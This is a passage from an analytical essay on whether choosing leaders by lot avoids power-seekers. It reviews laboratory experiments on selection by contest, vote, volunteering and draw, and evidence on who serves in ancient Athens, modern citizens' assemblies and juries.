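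The men who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance (support for hierarchies between groups), and lower on empathy and altruism. In *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland conclude that cruelty in such settings depends on both the person and the situation.

On scales from 1 to 5, most of the prison volunteers' average scores were close to the middle, and the largest difference from the other group was 0.68 points, for aggression. A statistical model based on the seven traits correctly identified which advertisement a man had answered 80% of the time, but guessing "ordinary study" for everybody would have been right 67% of the time.

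Part of the difference may come from people who stayed away, since losing good applicants makes a pool worse even if no more bad ones apply. The ordinary advertisement drew 61 suitable applicants in two weeks. The prison version drew 30 in about six weeks, and only after Carnahan and McFarland ran it in two more newspapers. The pay was the same, so the mention of prison probably discouraged many students, especially the gentler ones. Similarly, Brassiolo and colleagues' corruptible contract repelled honest people as well as attracting dishonest ones.

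The study is weak evidence about people who seek power, because the advertisement didn't offer authority over anyone, and Carnahan and McFarland think most applicants would have expected to be prisoners. When they asked 42 other students about the public image of guards and prisoners, the students described both as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating than ordinary men. The volunteers may therefore have liked the idea of a harsh environment, whether as guards or as prisoners. Carnahan and McFarland also never ran a mock prison, so nobody knows whether these men would have been crueller guards than the others.

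Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel explain the original cruelty differently. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, they argue that a role is unlikely to produce cruelty unless leaders persuade people that the cruelty serves a worthy cause. On that view, Zimbardo's team contributed to the result by encouraging the guards, and neither the volunteers' characters nor the role is enough to explain it.

In Carnahan and McFarland's real example, it is clearer who wanted the post. Two ringleaders of American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, had worked in prisons at home and asked to serve in the cell block where the abuse happened. Their company commander, who had no experience of prison work, agreed. He testified that he learned only afterwards that one of them had lost an earlier prison job for similar conduct. Drawing guards by lot would have made these two less likely to get the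 posting, but so would checking their employment records.

### From first jobs to high office

None of these experiments involved people competing for great power. Gulzar and Khan chose village councils partly because parties and donors matter more at higher levels, where a talk at a public meeting would presumably have less effect. Barfort and colleagues asked mostly about students' first jobs after university. Hanna and Wang's students may have wanted government jobs more for security than for authority.

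Some of these people could still reach high office. Gulzar and Khan report that 22% of the politicians elected to the Punjab provincial assembly in 2018 had served in local government. In Denmark, all deputy secretaries and about 40% of members of parliament have degrees in one of the three fields that Barfort and colleagues studied. But the researchers did not follow their participants to see who reached high office.

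Small differences at the start could grow or disappear over a career. If cheats were 1.063 times as likely as others to go forward at each of five stages, they would be about 1.36 times as likely to reach the top. If parties or employers favoured honest people by the same small margin at every stage, the two effects would cancel out. The Swedish registers record careers in enough detail to test this, but they contain no measure of honesty.

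## Experiments that compare leaders drawn by lot with others

Other experimenters have changed only how the leader is chosen from among the candidates, whether by lot, a test, a vote or volunteering. These experiments are the closest to a trial of sortition, but a difference between winners and leaders drawn by lot can be hard to interpret, because a contest may pick a different kind of person, and winning may also change how the winner behaves or how followers treat the winner. The argument from character concerns only the person in charge, but in several of these experiments the followers matter just as much.

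### Quiz winners and lucky leaders

Margit Osterloh, who favours partly random selection, helped to test it in a laboratory. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues put 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six. Everyone took a timed quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In 48 groups, the top scorer became leader. In another 48, a computer drew the leader from all six members. In the remaining 48, it drew the leader from the three highest scorers, a method that the University of Basel once used to appoint professors.

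The leader then picked one of four ways to divide real money.

| Leader receives | Each of five followers receives | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

A point was worth about 11 US cents, so a leader who took 370 points instead of 210 gained about $18 and cost the followers about $110 in total. Berger and colleagues counted taking 270 or 370 points as an abuse of power, and 42 of the 144 leaders did so. The students evidently agreed with that standard. Before they knew who would lead, they said how a leader ought to divide the money, and in 139 of the 144 groups the most common answer was 210 or 220 points for the leader.

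Berger and colleagues expected overconfident people to behave worse after winning a contest than after being drawn by lot, because winning confirms their belief that they are exceptional, while being drawn reminds them that they were lucky. They measured overconfidence by asking the students to guess how many questions they had answered correctly and subtracting the true number. The table shows how many leaders took 270 or 370. The figures for leaders who weren't overconfident come from subtracting one set of published counts from another.

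| Leader | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 (39%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Random member | 6 of 17 (35%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Random pick from the top three | 3 of 25 (12%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |

The overconfident leaders behaved as predicted. If the method of selection made no difference to them, a gap as wide as that between 11 of 28 and 3 of 25 would arise by chance in about one in 40 experiments. Berger and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for how far each leader misjudged their score. For leaders one standard deviation more overconfident than average, the estimated chance of a selfish choice was 42% for top scorers, 32% for random members and 10% for random picks from the top three.

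The other leaders did the opposite. Ten of the 23 drawn from the top three took a selfish share, and nine of those took the full 370. For leaders one standard deviation less confident than average, the model's estimated chance of a selfish choice is 55% under partly random selection, compared with 15% for top scorers and 27% for random members.

The two effects almost exactly cancel out. Across all leaders, the method of selection made no significant difference to selfishness, and by the published counts followers received an average of about 160 points under all three methods. The model also shows where the effect changes direction. If *C* is the number of questions by which a leader overestimated their score, then

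ln(odds of a selfish choice after a draw from the top three / odds for a top scorer) = 0.239 − 0.541 × *C*.

This is zero when *C* is about 0.44. The average student overestimated their score by about a third of a question, so partly random selection was associated with better behaviour in leaders who were more overconfident than average, and with worse behaviour in nearly all other leaders.

Berger and colleagues still conclude that partly random selection significantly reduces hubris. They define hubris as the abuse of power by people who are overconfident, so a leader who underrated their own quiz score can't show it, however much they take. A follower who gets 10 points is equally badly off under either kind of leader. Berger and colleagues call their results for underconfident leaders inconclusive and leave them to future research.

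The experiment is also too small to show that the selection method makes no difference. With 48 leaders in each condition, partly random selection could plausibly make selfish choices about 22 percentage points less common than a contest does, or 14 points more common.

### Who counts as overconfident

Berger and colleagues point out that chief executives tend to be more narcissistic than students, so partly random selection might work better on real leaders. The following estimates use their counts and assume that overconfident and other leaders would behave as they did in Zurich. Drawing leaders by lot from the top three scorers would reduce selfishness overall if more than about 46% of leaders were overconfident. If 80% were, about 35% of top scorers would take a selfish share, compared with 18% of leaders drawn from the top three.

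This holds only if the overconfident leaders were the same kind of people under each method, and they may not have been. The students guessed their scores after learning who the leader was. A leader chosen for having the top score had just learned that they had beaten the other five, and would naturally guess higher. A leader drawn from the top three learned only that they were in the better half, and one drawn from all six learned nothing about how they had done. The same student could therefore count as underconfident when drawn by lot but overconfident when chosen for the top score.

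Random assignment makes the three sets of 48 leaders comparable, but not the groups that the researchers formed afterwards. Berger and colleagues adjusted for gender, willingness to take risks and selfishness in an earlier game, and the pattern remained. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from differences in who fell into each group, but doesn't rule it out. The comparison of all the leaders is more reliable and shows almost no difference.

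Leaders' choices in the earlier game predicted their selfishness much better than the method of selection did. In that game, one player could hand over 10 units of money, which the experimenters tripled, leaving the second player with 40. The second player could then return half or keep everything. Other things equal, leaders who had chosen to keep everything had about ten times the odds of later taking 270 or 370 points as those who had chosen to return half. If an employer could observe how candidates treat people when they gain nothing by being decent, that would help more in avoiding selfish leaders than adding a draw would. But candidates who knew the purpose of such a test would presumably return half.

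Quiz winners may have taken more because they thought the best performer deserved more, rather than out of selfishness. To test this, Berger and colleagues told each of 168 other students how one kind of leader got the post and how well such leaders and their followers had scored, then asked what division would be fair. For top scorers, 55% chose 220 for the leader and 190 for each follower. For both kinds of random leader, just over half chose an equal split. Only 7% thought a top scorer should take 270, and nobody chose 370. So people think winning earns a bonus, but a very small one.

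### What the draw costs in ability

Top scorers answered an average of 15.5 questions correctly, while leaders drawn by lot from the top three answered 12.1. Statistical theory predicts roughly this difference if scores follow a bell curve, because the best of six people is on average 1.27 SD above the mean and a random pick from the best three is 0.70 SD above it. If the test correlates at *r* with fitness for the post, drawing from the top three of six candidates lowers the leader's expected fitness by about 0.56 × *r* SD compared with choosing the top scorer. With 100 candidates the loss falls to about 0.3 × *r* SD, because the top three scores are closer together.

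Leaders drawn from all six members answered 11.8 questions correctly, almost as many as those drawn from the top three. Their groups averaged only 9.9, so this was luck. A fair draw should produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. Berger and colleagues consider the imbalance harmless, and quiz scores did predict selfishness poorly. But the imbalance means the experiment understates how much ability a pure lottery gives up.

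Berger and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which a well-designed, partly random method always produces more welfare than a contest. Their proof includes the case where winning a contest makes nobody behave worse. A draw then has no misconduct to prevent and can only let in less able leaders, so it shouldn't produce more welfare. The result seems to come from how the model weights the different types of leader, and it adds little to the argument for a draw.

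### Group decisions in the desert

An older set of experiments seems to favour a pure lottery. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), Haslam, McGarty and colleagues compared small groups with different kinds of leader. In one task, according to Martin's (2003) summary of the work, the members imagined that their minibus had overturned in the desert and chose the items that would be most useful for survival.

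Haslam and colleagues compared groups whose leader was picked at random, groups that chose one informally, and groups led by whoever scored highest on a leadership questionnaire. Groups with a random leader performed best. In a second experiment they also did better than groups with no appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. The researchers then described the set-up to people who didn't know the results, and according to Martin none of them predicted the outcome. Even the members of groups with random leaders rated their own groups as less effective.

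The experiment shows that the questionnaire used to pick leaders formally was a poor screen for this task. People who think highly of themselves may score well on it whether or not they can lead. Corporate Rebels, a website for managers, goes too far in concluding that formally picking the best leader was no better than not picking one, because a better screen might have beaten the lottery. In a 1965 experiment by Goldman and Fraas, groups did best when the experimenters chose the leader for ability at the task itself. Groups that elected a leader came second, ahead of groups with an arbitrary leader or none.

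The evidence is also limited. The first experiment had 188 students and the second 167. Each group had at least three people, so each experiment had at most about 60 groups, divided among the methods. A follow-up by Henningsen, Henningsen and colleagues, *It's Good to Be Leader* (2004), again compared random with systematic selection. In an undergraduate thesis, *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* (2008), Marsh counts the follow-up as support for the earlier result.

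Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who have earned the post may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of unity. If so, the harm comes from winning the post, and the same people might have led well if they had got it by luck. But the comparison can't separate this explanation from others, because choosing by questionnaire also put different people in charge, and the followers knew how their leader had been chosen.

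### When followers listen too much

*The strength of weak leaders* (Buechel, Klößner and colleagues, 2019) compared teams whose leaders the experimenters chose for competence, for self-confidence or at random. Teams repeatedly guessed the answers to questions, passing information through a central leader, and earned money for accuracy. Teams with random leaders did no worse than teams whose leaders were chosen for competence, and better than teams whose leaders were chosen for self-confidence.

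This was largely due to the followers. Leaders chosen for competence or confidence had too much influence on the team, which Buechel and colleagues attributed to the team being told how the leaders had been chosen. People also tended to be slow to change their minds. As a result, the team made too little use of what its other members knew.

An imaginary team of five shows how an able leader can make a team less accurate. Suppose that each member's guess is typically off by 10, that their errors are independent, and that the team's answer gives the leader's guess a weight of *w* and divides the rest equally among the other four. If the leader's own typical error is *a*, the typical error of the team's answer is

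√(*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)² × 10² / 4).

If the leader is average and the leader's guess counts as one of five, *w* is 0.2, *a* is 10 and the team is typically off by about 4.5. If an abler leader takes over, whose guesses are typically off by only 8, but the leader's guess counts for half, the team's error rises to about 4.7. With the same able leader at a weight of 0.2, the error would fall to 4.3. The team needs both an abler leader and less deference, and a lottery only reduces deference.

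This doesn't involve the leader's honesty or love of power. But real selectors reward self-confidence, and van de Wardt and colleagues found that people who scored low on honesty-humility were more likely to feel qualified for office. Selectors may therefore do worse than a lottery if they take confidence as evidence of ability, but they can benefit from measuring ability directly, provided that the rest of the team keeps talking.

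### When followers need to listen

Deference is useful when a group has to act together. Reuben and Timko (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Elected Male and Female Leaders and Team Coordination*, tested this at a university in Guatemala, with students in teams of five. In each round, each member chose how many hours, from 0 to 40, to give to a joint project. Everyone's bonus depended on whoever gave the fewest hours:

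earnings = 200 − 5 × own hours + 6 × lowest hours in the team.

Each member earns 240 points if everyone gives 40 hours and 200 if everyone gives none, but someone who gives 40 hours while a teammate gives none earns nothing. If each of the other four gives either 40 hours or none, giving 40 is worthwhile only if the chance that all four give 40 is above 5/6, which means being about 96% sure of each of them. After eight rounds without a leader, every one of the 29 teams had at least one member who gave nothing.

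Reuben and Timko then introduced a leader, who served for three rounds and could send the team one written message. Members first said whether they wanted the post, and about three quarters did. In some teams the members voted by ranking the candidates, while in others a computer drew a candidate by lot.

The published version, for which Reuben and Timko (2018) added ten more teams with elections, gives these figures for how often everyone in the team gave the full 40 hours:

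| Leader | First three rounds with a leader | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Elected man | 67% | 78% |
| Elected woman | 17% | 75% |
| Man drawn by lot | 30% | 37% |
| Woman drawn by lot | 20% | 46% |

In the later rounds, members of teams with elected leaders earned an average of 221 points, while those with leaders drawn by lot earned around 200, no more than if no one had given anything.

At first, only men benefited from being elected. Voters saw only an identification number and a cartoon portrait that showed each candidate's gender, so they can't have picked the more able men. More likely, followers expected one another to obey a man the team had elected. In the original 29 teams, every follower gave 40 hours when an elected man asked for 40, compared with 63% when the man had been drawn by lot.

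In later rounds elections had a second advantage over drawing a leader by lot every term, because teams could keep leaders who succeeded. Teams that had reached 40 hours re-elected 76% of their male leaders and 85% of their female ones. Teams that had fallen short re-elected 67% of the men but only 20% of the women, which is partly why the women who remained leaders did as well as the men.

Reuben and Timko cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Brandts, Cooper and Weber found that elected leaders were better than randomly chosen ones at rescuing teams that had failed to cooperate. Levy and colleagues found that messages from elected leaders did more to raise contributions to a common fund.

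Leaders in the experiment could only make suggestions, and everyone gained if the team followed them, so a selfish leader had no reason to mislead anyone. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about corruption. It does show that a leader drawn by lot may have trouble getting people to cooperate, which matters less on a panel that votes than in a post that involves giving directions. Because the leaders were drawn from volunteers, the experiment can't show whether people who didn't want the post would have led better.

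### Volunteers who pay to lead

Volunteer leaders tend to do well in experiments where leading costs money. These experiments usually use a public goods game. For example, four people might each have 20 coins and put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among them. A player gets back only half of each coin they give, so a selfish player gives nothing, although everyone would end up with 40 coins if they all gave everything. The leader contributes first, where the others can see it. If the leader gives all 20 coins and nobody follows, the leader ends up with 10 and the others with 30 each.

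Rivas and Sutter (2011), in *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games*, compared groups in which any member could volunteer to go first with groups in which the experimenters imposed a leader. Contributions were significantly higher with volunteers. Their earlier working paper, *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (2008), describes voluntary leadership as much more efficient and finds that contributing in sequence doesn't help by itself. In another experiment, *To lead or not to lead*, groups with voluntary leaders also outperformed groups with involuntary ones.

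People who volunteer to lead may be more generous than the average group member, and followers may take volunteering as a sign of good faith. Choosing leaders by lot would lose both advantages.

But volunteers don't do better in every such game. When output depends on the smallest contribution, as in Reuben and Timko's teams, volunteers and randomly assigned leaders did equally well. When some members gain more from the pot than others, both kinds of leader had only small effects. Volunteers set somewhat better examples, and followers took more advantage of them.

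These results are consistent with those of Brassiolo and colleagues, whose corruptible contract attracted the most dishonest participants, because volunteering for a post is a bad sign mainly when the post appeals to bad people. The contract offered a chance to take money, whereas leading a public goods game means risking your own money for other people. Plato's reluctant rulers likewise take office as a burden, not for its rewards.

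### Winning power and having it

The evidence that winning makes people worse remains weak. Colman and colleagues did not find that winners cheat more, and in Zurich, leaders who had won a contest were about as selfish overall as those chosen by chance. The remaining support comes from the result for overconfident winners, which depends on a measure taken after they had won.

The amount of power leaders have has a much clearer effect than how they are chosen. Berger and colleagues took their money game from Bendahan and colleagues, whose randomly appointed leaders took extra money twice as often when they had the most power as when they had the least, a difference of 39 percentage points. In Zurich, changing the method of selection moved the corresponding figure by only 4 points, from 31% to 27%. The two experiments used different students and payments, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable,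 but the gap is wide. An organisation worried about selfish leaders would probably gain more by removing the option to take 370 than by changing how it picks leaders.

### Matching the experiments to the claims

Each experiment bears on a different part of the idea that the wrong people get power.

| Experiment | What varied | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Contest, draw, or draw from the top three | Winning makes people worse |
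| Haslam and colleagues | Questionnaire, informal choice or draw | Selectors favour the unfit, mixed with the effects of winning |
| Buechel and colleagues | Competence, self-confidence or draw | Selectors favour the unfit, if they go by confidence |
| Reuben and Timko | Vote or draw among volunteers | None directly, since it concerns how followers respond |
| Rivas and Sutter | Volunteers or imposed leaders | The unfit come forward more often |
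| Bendahan and colleagues | Amount of power | Holding power makes people worse |

Berger and colleagues say they tested how a contest affects overconfident people, not whether contests put too many of them in charge. Every participant in Zurich took the quiz, whether or not they wanted the post, and there is no obvious reason why a general-knowledge quiz would favour domineering people, though job interviews and election campaigns might.

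None of these experiments compares leaders whom others chose from a pool of applicants with leaders drawn at random from everyone, the comparison needed to test the power-seeking argument. Grosch and colleagues tested part of this, but without interviewers or voters. In a fuller test, experimenters would offer a post with control of money that the holder could misuse, let people apply or decline, and have other participants interview the applicants. They would then give the post to the interviewers' choice in half the groups and to a random member in the rest. If they also kept the selection method secret from some leaders and followers, they could tell whether any difference came from who was in charge or from knowing how that person was chosen.

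## Who serves when real bodies are drawn by lot

In most of these experiments, people drawn as leader couldn't refuse. Outside the laboratory they usually can, and the fewer who accept, the more the membership of the body depends on who wanted to serve.

### Volunteers in Athens

Each year Athens drew its councillors and magistrates from men who had volunteered. *Athens as a democratic precedent* (2017), a post on Equality by Lot, describes a Council of 500 that ran the city from day to day and oversaw many boards of ten magistrates.

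An ambitious man could therefore enter the draw, but he couldn't improve his chances by canvassing, and he couldn't stay long. Councillors had to be at least 30 and could serve only two years in their lives. Most other posts filled by lot were open to a man only once.

Because of these limits, a large part of the citizen body had to serve on the Council. Between 250 and 500 new men had to join each year, depending on how many came back for a second term. Historians often put the number of adult male citizens in the fourth century BC at about 30,000, which would mean that perhaps 800 turned 30 each year. Roughly a third to three fifths of the men who reached that age must have served. A group that large can't consist mainly of unusually ambitious people, even if every one of them volunteered. The estimate is rough, and it covers only citizen men, since women, slaves and resident foreigners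 had no part in politics.

*From the Whole Citizen Body?* (Taylor 2007) compares Athenians who gained office by lot with those who were elected. The lot spread offices widely across Attica, the territory around Athens, while elections favoured districts near the city. Men from distant villages were apparently willing to serve if they didn't have to win a vote first. This is good evidence that the volunteers came from all over Attica, but it is little evidence of their character.

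Athens relied on checks to deal with bad volunteers. Before a man took office, examiners asked about his parents' citizenship, how he treated his parents, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. Any citizen could object to him. The examination covered his standing as a citizen but not his ability to do the job. When his year ended, auditors went through his accounts, and any citizen could accuse him of misconduct. This partly answers Hamilton's worry about officials who must leave on a fixed date, because a man who couldn't hope for another term still had to fear the audit.

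### From the invitation to the panel

Modern organisers also draw from volunteers, but from a far smaller share of the population. They send invitations at random, then hold a second draw among those who accept, balanced by age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible residents. Flanigan and colleagues report in their 2020 paper on self-selection that 1,715 people volunteered for the 110 seats.

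That rate is typical. Initial acceptance is usually well below 10%, according to *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*. Most of the figures below come from Jacquet (2017), *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*. A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who meet to discuss a policy question.

| Assembly | How organisers made contact | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
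| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | Letter | 2.9% |
| G1000, Belgium, 2011 | Phone, with repeat calls | 3.0% |
| G100, a Belgian town, 2014 | Phone | 2.6% |
| Climate Citizens Parliament, a Belgian province, 2015 | Letter | 3.0% |
| British Columbia, on electoral reform | Letter | 7.4% |
| Netherlands, on electoral reform | Letter | 6.2% |
| Ontario, on electoral reform | Letter | 5.7% |

The Australian Citizens' Parliament and a group of local citizens' juries in Spain did much better, reaching about 30%, though Jacquet warns that organisers calculate these rates in very different ways. More people drop out after being selected. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports that 70% of those selected turned up for the G1000, 63% in British Columbia and 52% in the Netherlands.

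A body meant to be chosen by lot can end up recruiting most of its members in other ways. The G100's organisers called 115 random phone numbers and got three members. The other 44 came through friends, family and advertisements.

The second draw can correct for differences in who accepts an invitation. Suppose that 30% of the population are graduates, and that 6% of graduates accept, compared with 2% of everyone else. If organisers invite 10,000 people, 180 graduates and 140 others join the pool. A simple draw of 40 people from this pool would give graduates 22.5 seats on average, although 12 would match their share of the population.

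The method in the 2020 paper instead gives each volunteer a chance of

*k* × (1/*q*) / Σ(1/*q*),

where *k* is the number of seats, *q* is the volunteer's probability of accepting, and the sum covers everyone in the pool. Here 1/*q* is about 16.7 for a graduate and 50 for anyone else, and the sum is 10,000. Each graduate in the pool therefore has a 6.7% chance of a seat and everyone else has a 20% chance, which gives graduates 12 seats and the others 28. Seen from the moment the letters go out, everyone invited has the same 0.4% chance.

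Most organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and use software to find a panel that meets all of them. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that one widely used program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In a pool of 1,727 people for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4% but the lowest was at most 0.03%. The volunteers with the lowest chances tended to belong to several over-represented groups. A new algorithm, which makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, raised it to 2.6%. This makes the draw much fairer among volunteers, but it still excludes people who ignored the invitation.

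Without any balancing, a panel looks much like its pool. In Lisbon, which used no quotas, members of the citizens' assembly more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, as elected officials do, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*

### What balancing leaves alone

Suppose a tenth of the people in each education group have a strong appetite for influence, and they accept five times as often as the rest. The weighted draw still produces 12 graduates and 28 others, but about 14 of the 40 members will have a strong appetite for influence, instead of 4, because nobody measured that trait.

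The pool of volunteers for Climate Assembly UK shows that real differences can be larger than this. Organisers asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and only four said "not at all". Their share of the population would have given such people 6.5 seats, so even a panel that included all four would have had too few. On these figures, about one in 900 of the unconcerned people who were invited agreed to take part, compared with about one in 33 of everyone else.

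A panel can also match the public in age, sex and education and still differ from it politically. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a panel of 50 residents, the Good Council, decide how to give away €25 million. The organisers invited 10,000 people at random, used an algorithm of the kind described in the 2021 paper, and offered members payment, childcare and interpreters. In *The Good Council* (2025), Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues compared the members with volunteers who were not selected and with a separate sample of the public. The panel was demographically representative, but people willing to join it were more politically engaged and more in favour of redistributing wealth than the public.

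One remedy is to balance the draw on more characteristics. Frequent voters were over-represented among the 2,004 people available for a Swiss assembly in 2025. The organisers balanced the second draw by political orientation and voting frequency as well as the usual characteristics. Citizens' Assembly 2025's *Composition* reports that this largely corrected the imbalance, though people who seldom vote remained slightly under-represented. Organisers could in principle do the same with a personality questionnaire, but a volunteer who wanted a seat could easily give false answers about their honesty.

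There is less evidence about personality. Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Personalities?*, studied nine one-day assemblies on the pandemic, which Austria held in 2023 after inviting 14,999 people. They measured locus of control, which is how far people think their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 316 members who answered averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 for 2,603 people in a survey of the public, a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because the survey was aimed at people aged 18 to 59 and mostly answered online, while the assemblies also included older people, who scored a little higher.

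Even a weak link between a trait and willingness to serve can produce a gap of this size when few people take part. If willingness follows a bell curve and only the most willing 2% join, they are on average 2.4 SD more willing than the public. A correlation of 0.26 between willingness and the trait then puts them about 0.63 SD above average on the trait. If 60% of people joined, as in the highest estimate for the Athenian Council, the same correlation would produce a gap of only 0.17 SD.

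A strong belief in one's own influence may well make someone a more useful member, but it is probably also common among people who run for office. According to Bechtold and colleagues, Jennstål (2018), in *Deliberative participation and personality*, found that extraverted people and people open to experience were more willing to take part in such panels. Scott and Medeiros found the same two traits among municipal candidates in Canada, so assemblies and elections may attract somewhat similar people. But none of these studies of assemblies measured honesty or the Dark Triad, so they don't show whether the people who accept are less fit to hold power.

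As in the Pakistani villages, the wording of the invitation mattered. Bechtold and colleagues tested three letters: a standard one that asked for ideas and solutions, one that asked for experiences, and one that stressed personal views and giving a voice to people who are rarely heard. The third raised acceptance by about 17% compared with the standard one. The members it recruited also scored 0.13 points lower on locus of control, which closed perhaps a quarter of the gap with the public.

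### Why people say no

Jacquet interviewed 34 people who had declined to join the three Belgian assemblies in the table. They gave six kinds of reason, and many gave more than one. Most commonly, they wanted to spend the time on family or work, had something else on that day, or doubted that the assembly would achieve anything. Some felt they didn't know enough, disliked speaking in front of strangers, or distrusted anything to do with politics.

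Some of these reasons, such as a wedding on the same weekend, have nothing to do with fitness for power. But when people stay away because they feel incompetent or fear that others will judge them, the panel loses modest and shy members and becomes more confident on average. One retired man declined because an audience had once laughed at something he said at a local meeting.

Some people who doubt that a panel matters may care a great deal about influence. A businessman told Jacquet that he saw no point in a group without a powerful means of influence, and preferred an industry network with clear plans. An advisory panel may therefore put off some power-seekers. If it could pass laws, more people would probably accept, but they might include those power-seekers. The evidence so far comes mostly from weak and temporary bodies, so it is a poor guide to who would join Guerrero's well-paid legislatures.

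Selection by lot also brings in some people who might never have put themselves forward. In *Participation in the Good Council* (2025), people's reasons for accepting included new experiences, a chance to contribute ideas, and a duty to honour the selection, which mattered more to parents. People who stand for election have no similar duty, except perhaps when a party or neighbours ask them to stand.

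Volunteers can also be better suited to the work than people who don't take part. Jacquet cites a study of a forum in Louisiana that attracted more moderate people, who valued discussion. Jacquet also notes that panels over-represent men, older people and the better educated, but much less than traditional political activities do. A voluntary panel can therefore resemble the public much more closely than a parliament does, while still falling well short of a true random sample.

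### Compulsory service

Jury service is compulsory in common-law countries, and courts can punish people who ignore a summons. Courts still excuse some people, for reasons such as illness or hardship, and others never appear. How many of those summoned serve varies from court to court and depends partly on whether the court enforces the penalties.

Compulsion doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If a proportion *A* of the people drawn actually serve, then a group that makes up a proportion *s* of the population can fill at most

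*s* / *A*

of the seats on average. With 70% serving, a tenth of the population can't take more than about 14% of the seats, however keen they are. With 3% serving, they could take them all.

Which excuses a court or assembly accepts also affects who serves. If a court excuses people with small children, its juries will have too few parents, but this has no obvious effect on how many jurors want power. Letting anyone refuse without a reason is more likely to affect which personalities end up serving. An assembly could therefore excuse people who are ill or caring for someone, and require everyone else to serve.

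The main drawback of compulsory service is unwilling members. A jury trial usually lasts days or weeks, whereas a seat in one of Guerrero's legislatures is a full-time job for years. Jacquet spoke to one woman who had suffered from depression after a bereavement and couldn't face being looked at by strangers. Forcing someone like her to debate in public would be cruel, and probably useless to everybody else. Members who are forced to attend can also pay no attention. Imposed leaders did worse than volunteers in Rivas and Sutter's experiments.

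How much this matters depends on what members have to do. *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics* (2017), a blog post about Jacquet's article of the same title, describes a split among supporters of sortition. Some want legislative juries like the panels that approved laws in Athens, and favour near-compulsory service so that the panel resembles the public. Others want drawn assemblies to do everything an elected parliament does, and think conscripts would be disastrous. Each position makes sense for the body its supporters have in mind, because an unwilling juror can listen to two sides and vote, but writing a law takes months of effort that nobody can compel.

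### Who has influence in the room

A fair draw gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but the members may still have very unequal influence. Suppose that compulsory service reduces the number of influence-seekers on a panel of 40 from 14 to 4. If each of the four talks five times as much as any other member, together they will take up 36% of the speaking time, about the same as the 35% of seats that influence-seekers held on the voluntary panel. But they will have only a tenth of the votes, so the draw still limits their influence unless the other members follow whoever talks most.

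Evidence that some members gain extra influence comes mainly from smaller groups. Grijalva and colleagues summarised studies of discussion groups much like the small tables at a citizens' assembly, and found that narcissistic students were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders. Buechel and colleagues found that teams deferred too much to self-confident leaders. An assembly that elects its own spokespeople after a morning together may have both problems.

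Organisers can limit this. The Austrian assemblies on the pandemic used professional moderators and alternated between plenary sessions and groups of seven or eight. Athens had stricter rules. The Council's chairman was chosen by lot, served for one day and could never serve again. Jurors in the Athenian courts heard both sides and then voted in secret without discussing the case, so a domineering juror had little chance to sway the rest. But this also meant that jurors couldn't correct one another's mistakes, and a skilled speaker on either side could still mislead them all.

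Moderators, the staff who set the agenda and the experts who brief members also have influence. The Good Council provides a partial test of that influence. Its founder thought the government was doing too little about wealth inequality, and its members heard from academics, campaigning organisations and practitioners over six weekends. Because chance helped decide which volunteers got a seat, comparing members with the volunteers who missed out shows the effect of attending. Disslbacher and colleagues found that members learned a lot about the distribution of wealth and came to agree on details of tax policy, especially a tax-free allowance of €1 million, but their overall support for redistribution didn't rise.

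This is mildly reassuring, since the briefings didn't push members further towards the founder's general view. But most members supported redistribution from the start, which left little room for an increase. The agreement on €1 million is also hard to interpret, because members may have found the arguments for it convincing or may have chosen from a short list that somebody else had written. Researchers could find out by drawing several panels from the same pool, giving each one different experts and staff, and checking whether they reached the same conclusions.

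Staff influence probably grows as members' terms get shorter. Replacing all members every year stops them from entrenching themselves, but it leaves permanent officials as the only people who remember how things work. Guerrero's staggered terms reduce this problem but don't remove it. Two thirds of the members always have at least a year's experience, but the staff may have twenty.

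## Posts that need expertise and have been filled by lot

Athens filled hundreds of posts a year by lot, but it elected its generals. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, lists the other elected officials: the lower military officers, the treasurer of the military fund, the managers of the fund for festivals and the superintendent of the city's springs. A bad choice for one of these posts could lead to a lost battle, lost public money or a failure of the water supply.

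The Athenians also exempted military posts from their term limits. A man could be general as often as voters elected him, and Plutarch reports that Pericles held the post for fifteen years in a row. The posts that needed the most skill were therefore also the ones that an ambitious man could campaign for and keep. But according to the treatise, the people voted ten times a year on whether the generals were doing their job properly.

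Athens drew lots to choose the ten treasurers who looked after the goddess Athena's treasures, but the law restricted the draw to the richest class, presumably because a rich man could repay whatever went missing. By the time of the treatise, nobody enforced the restriction, and whoever won the draw served, however poor he was.

### Professors at Basel

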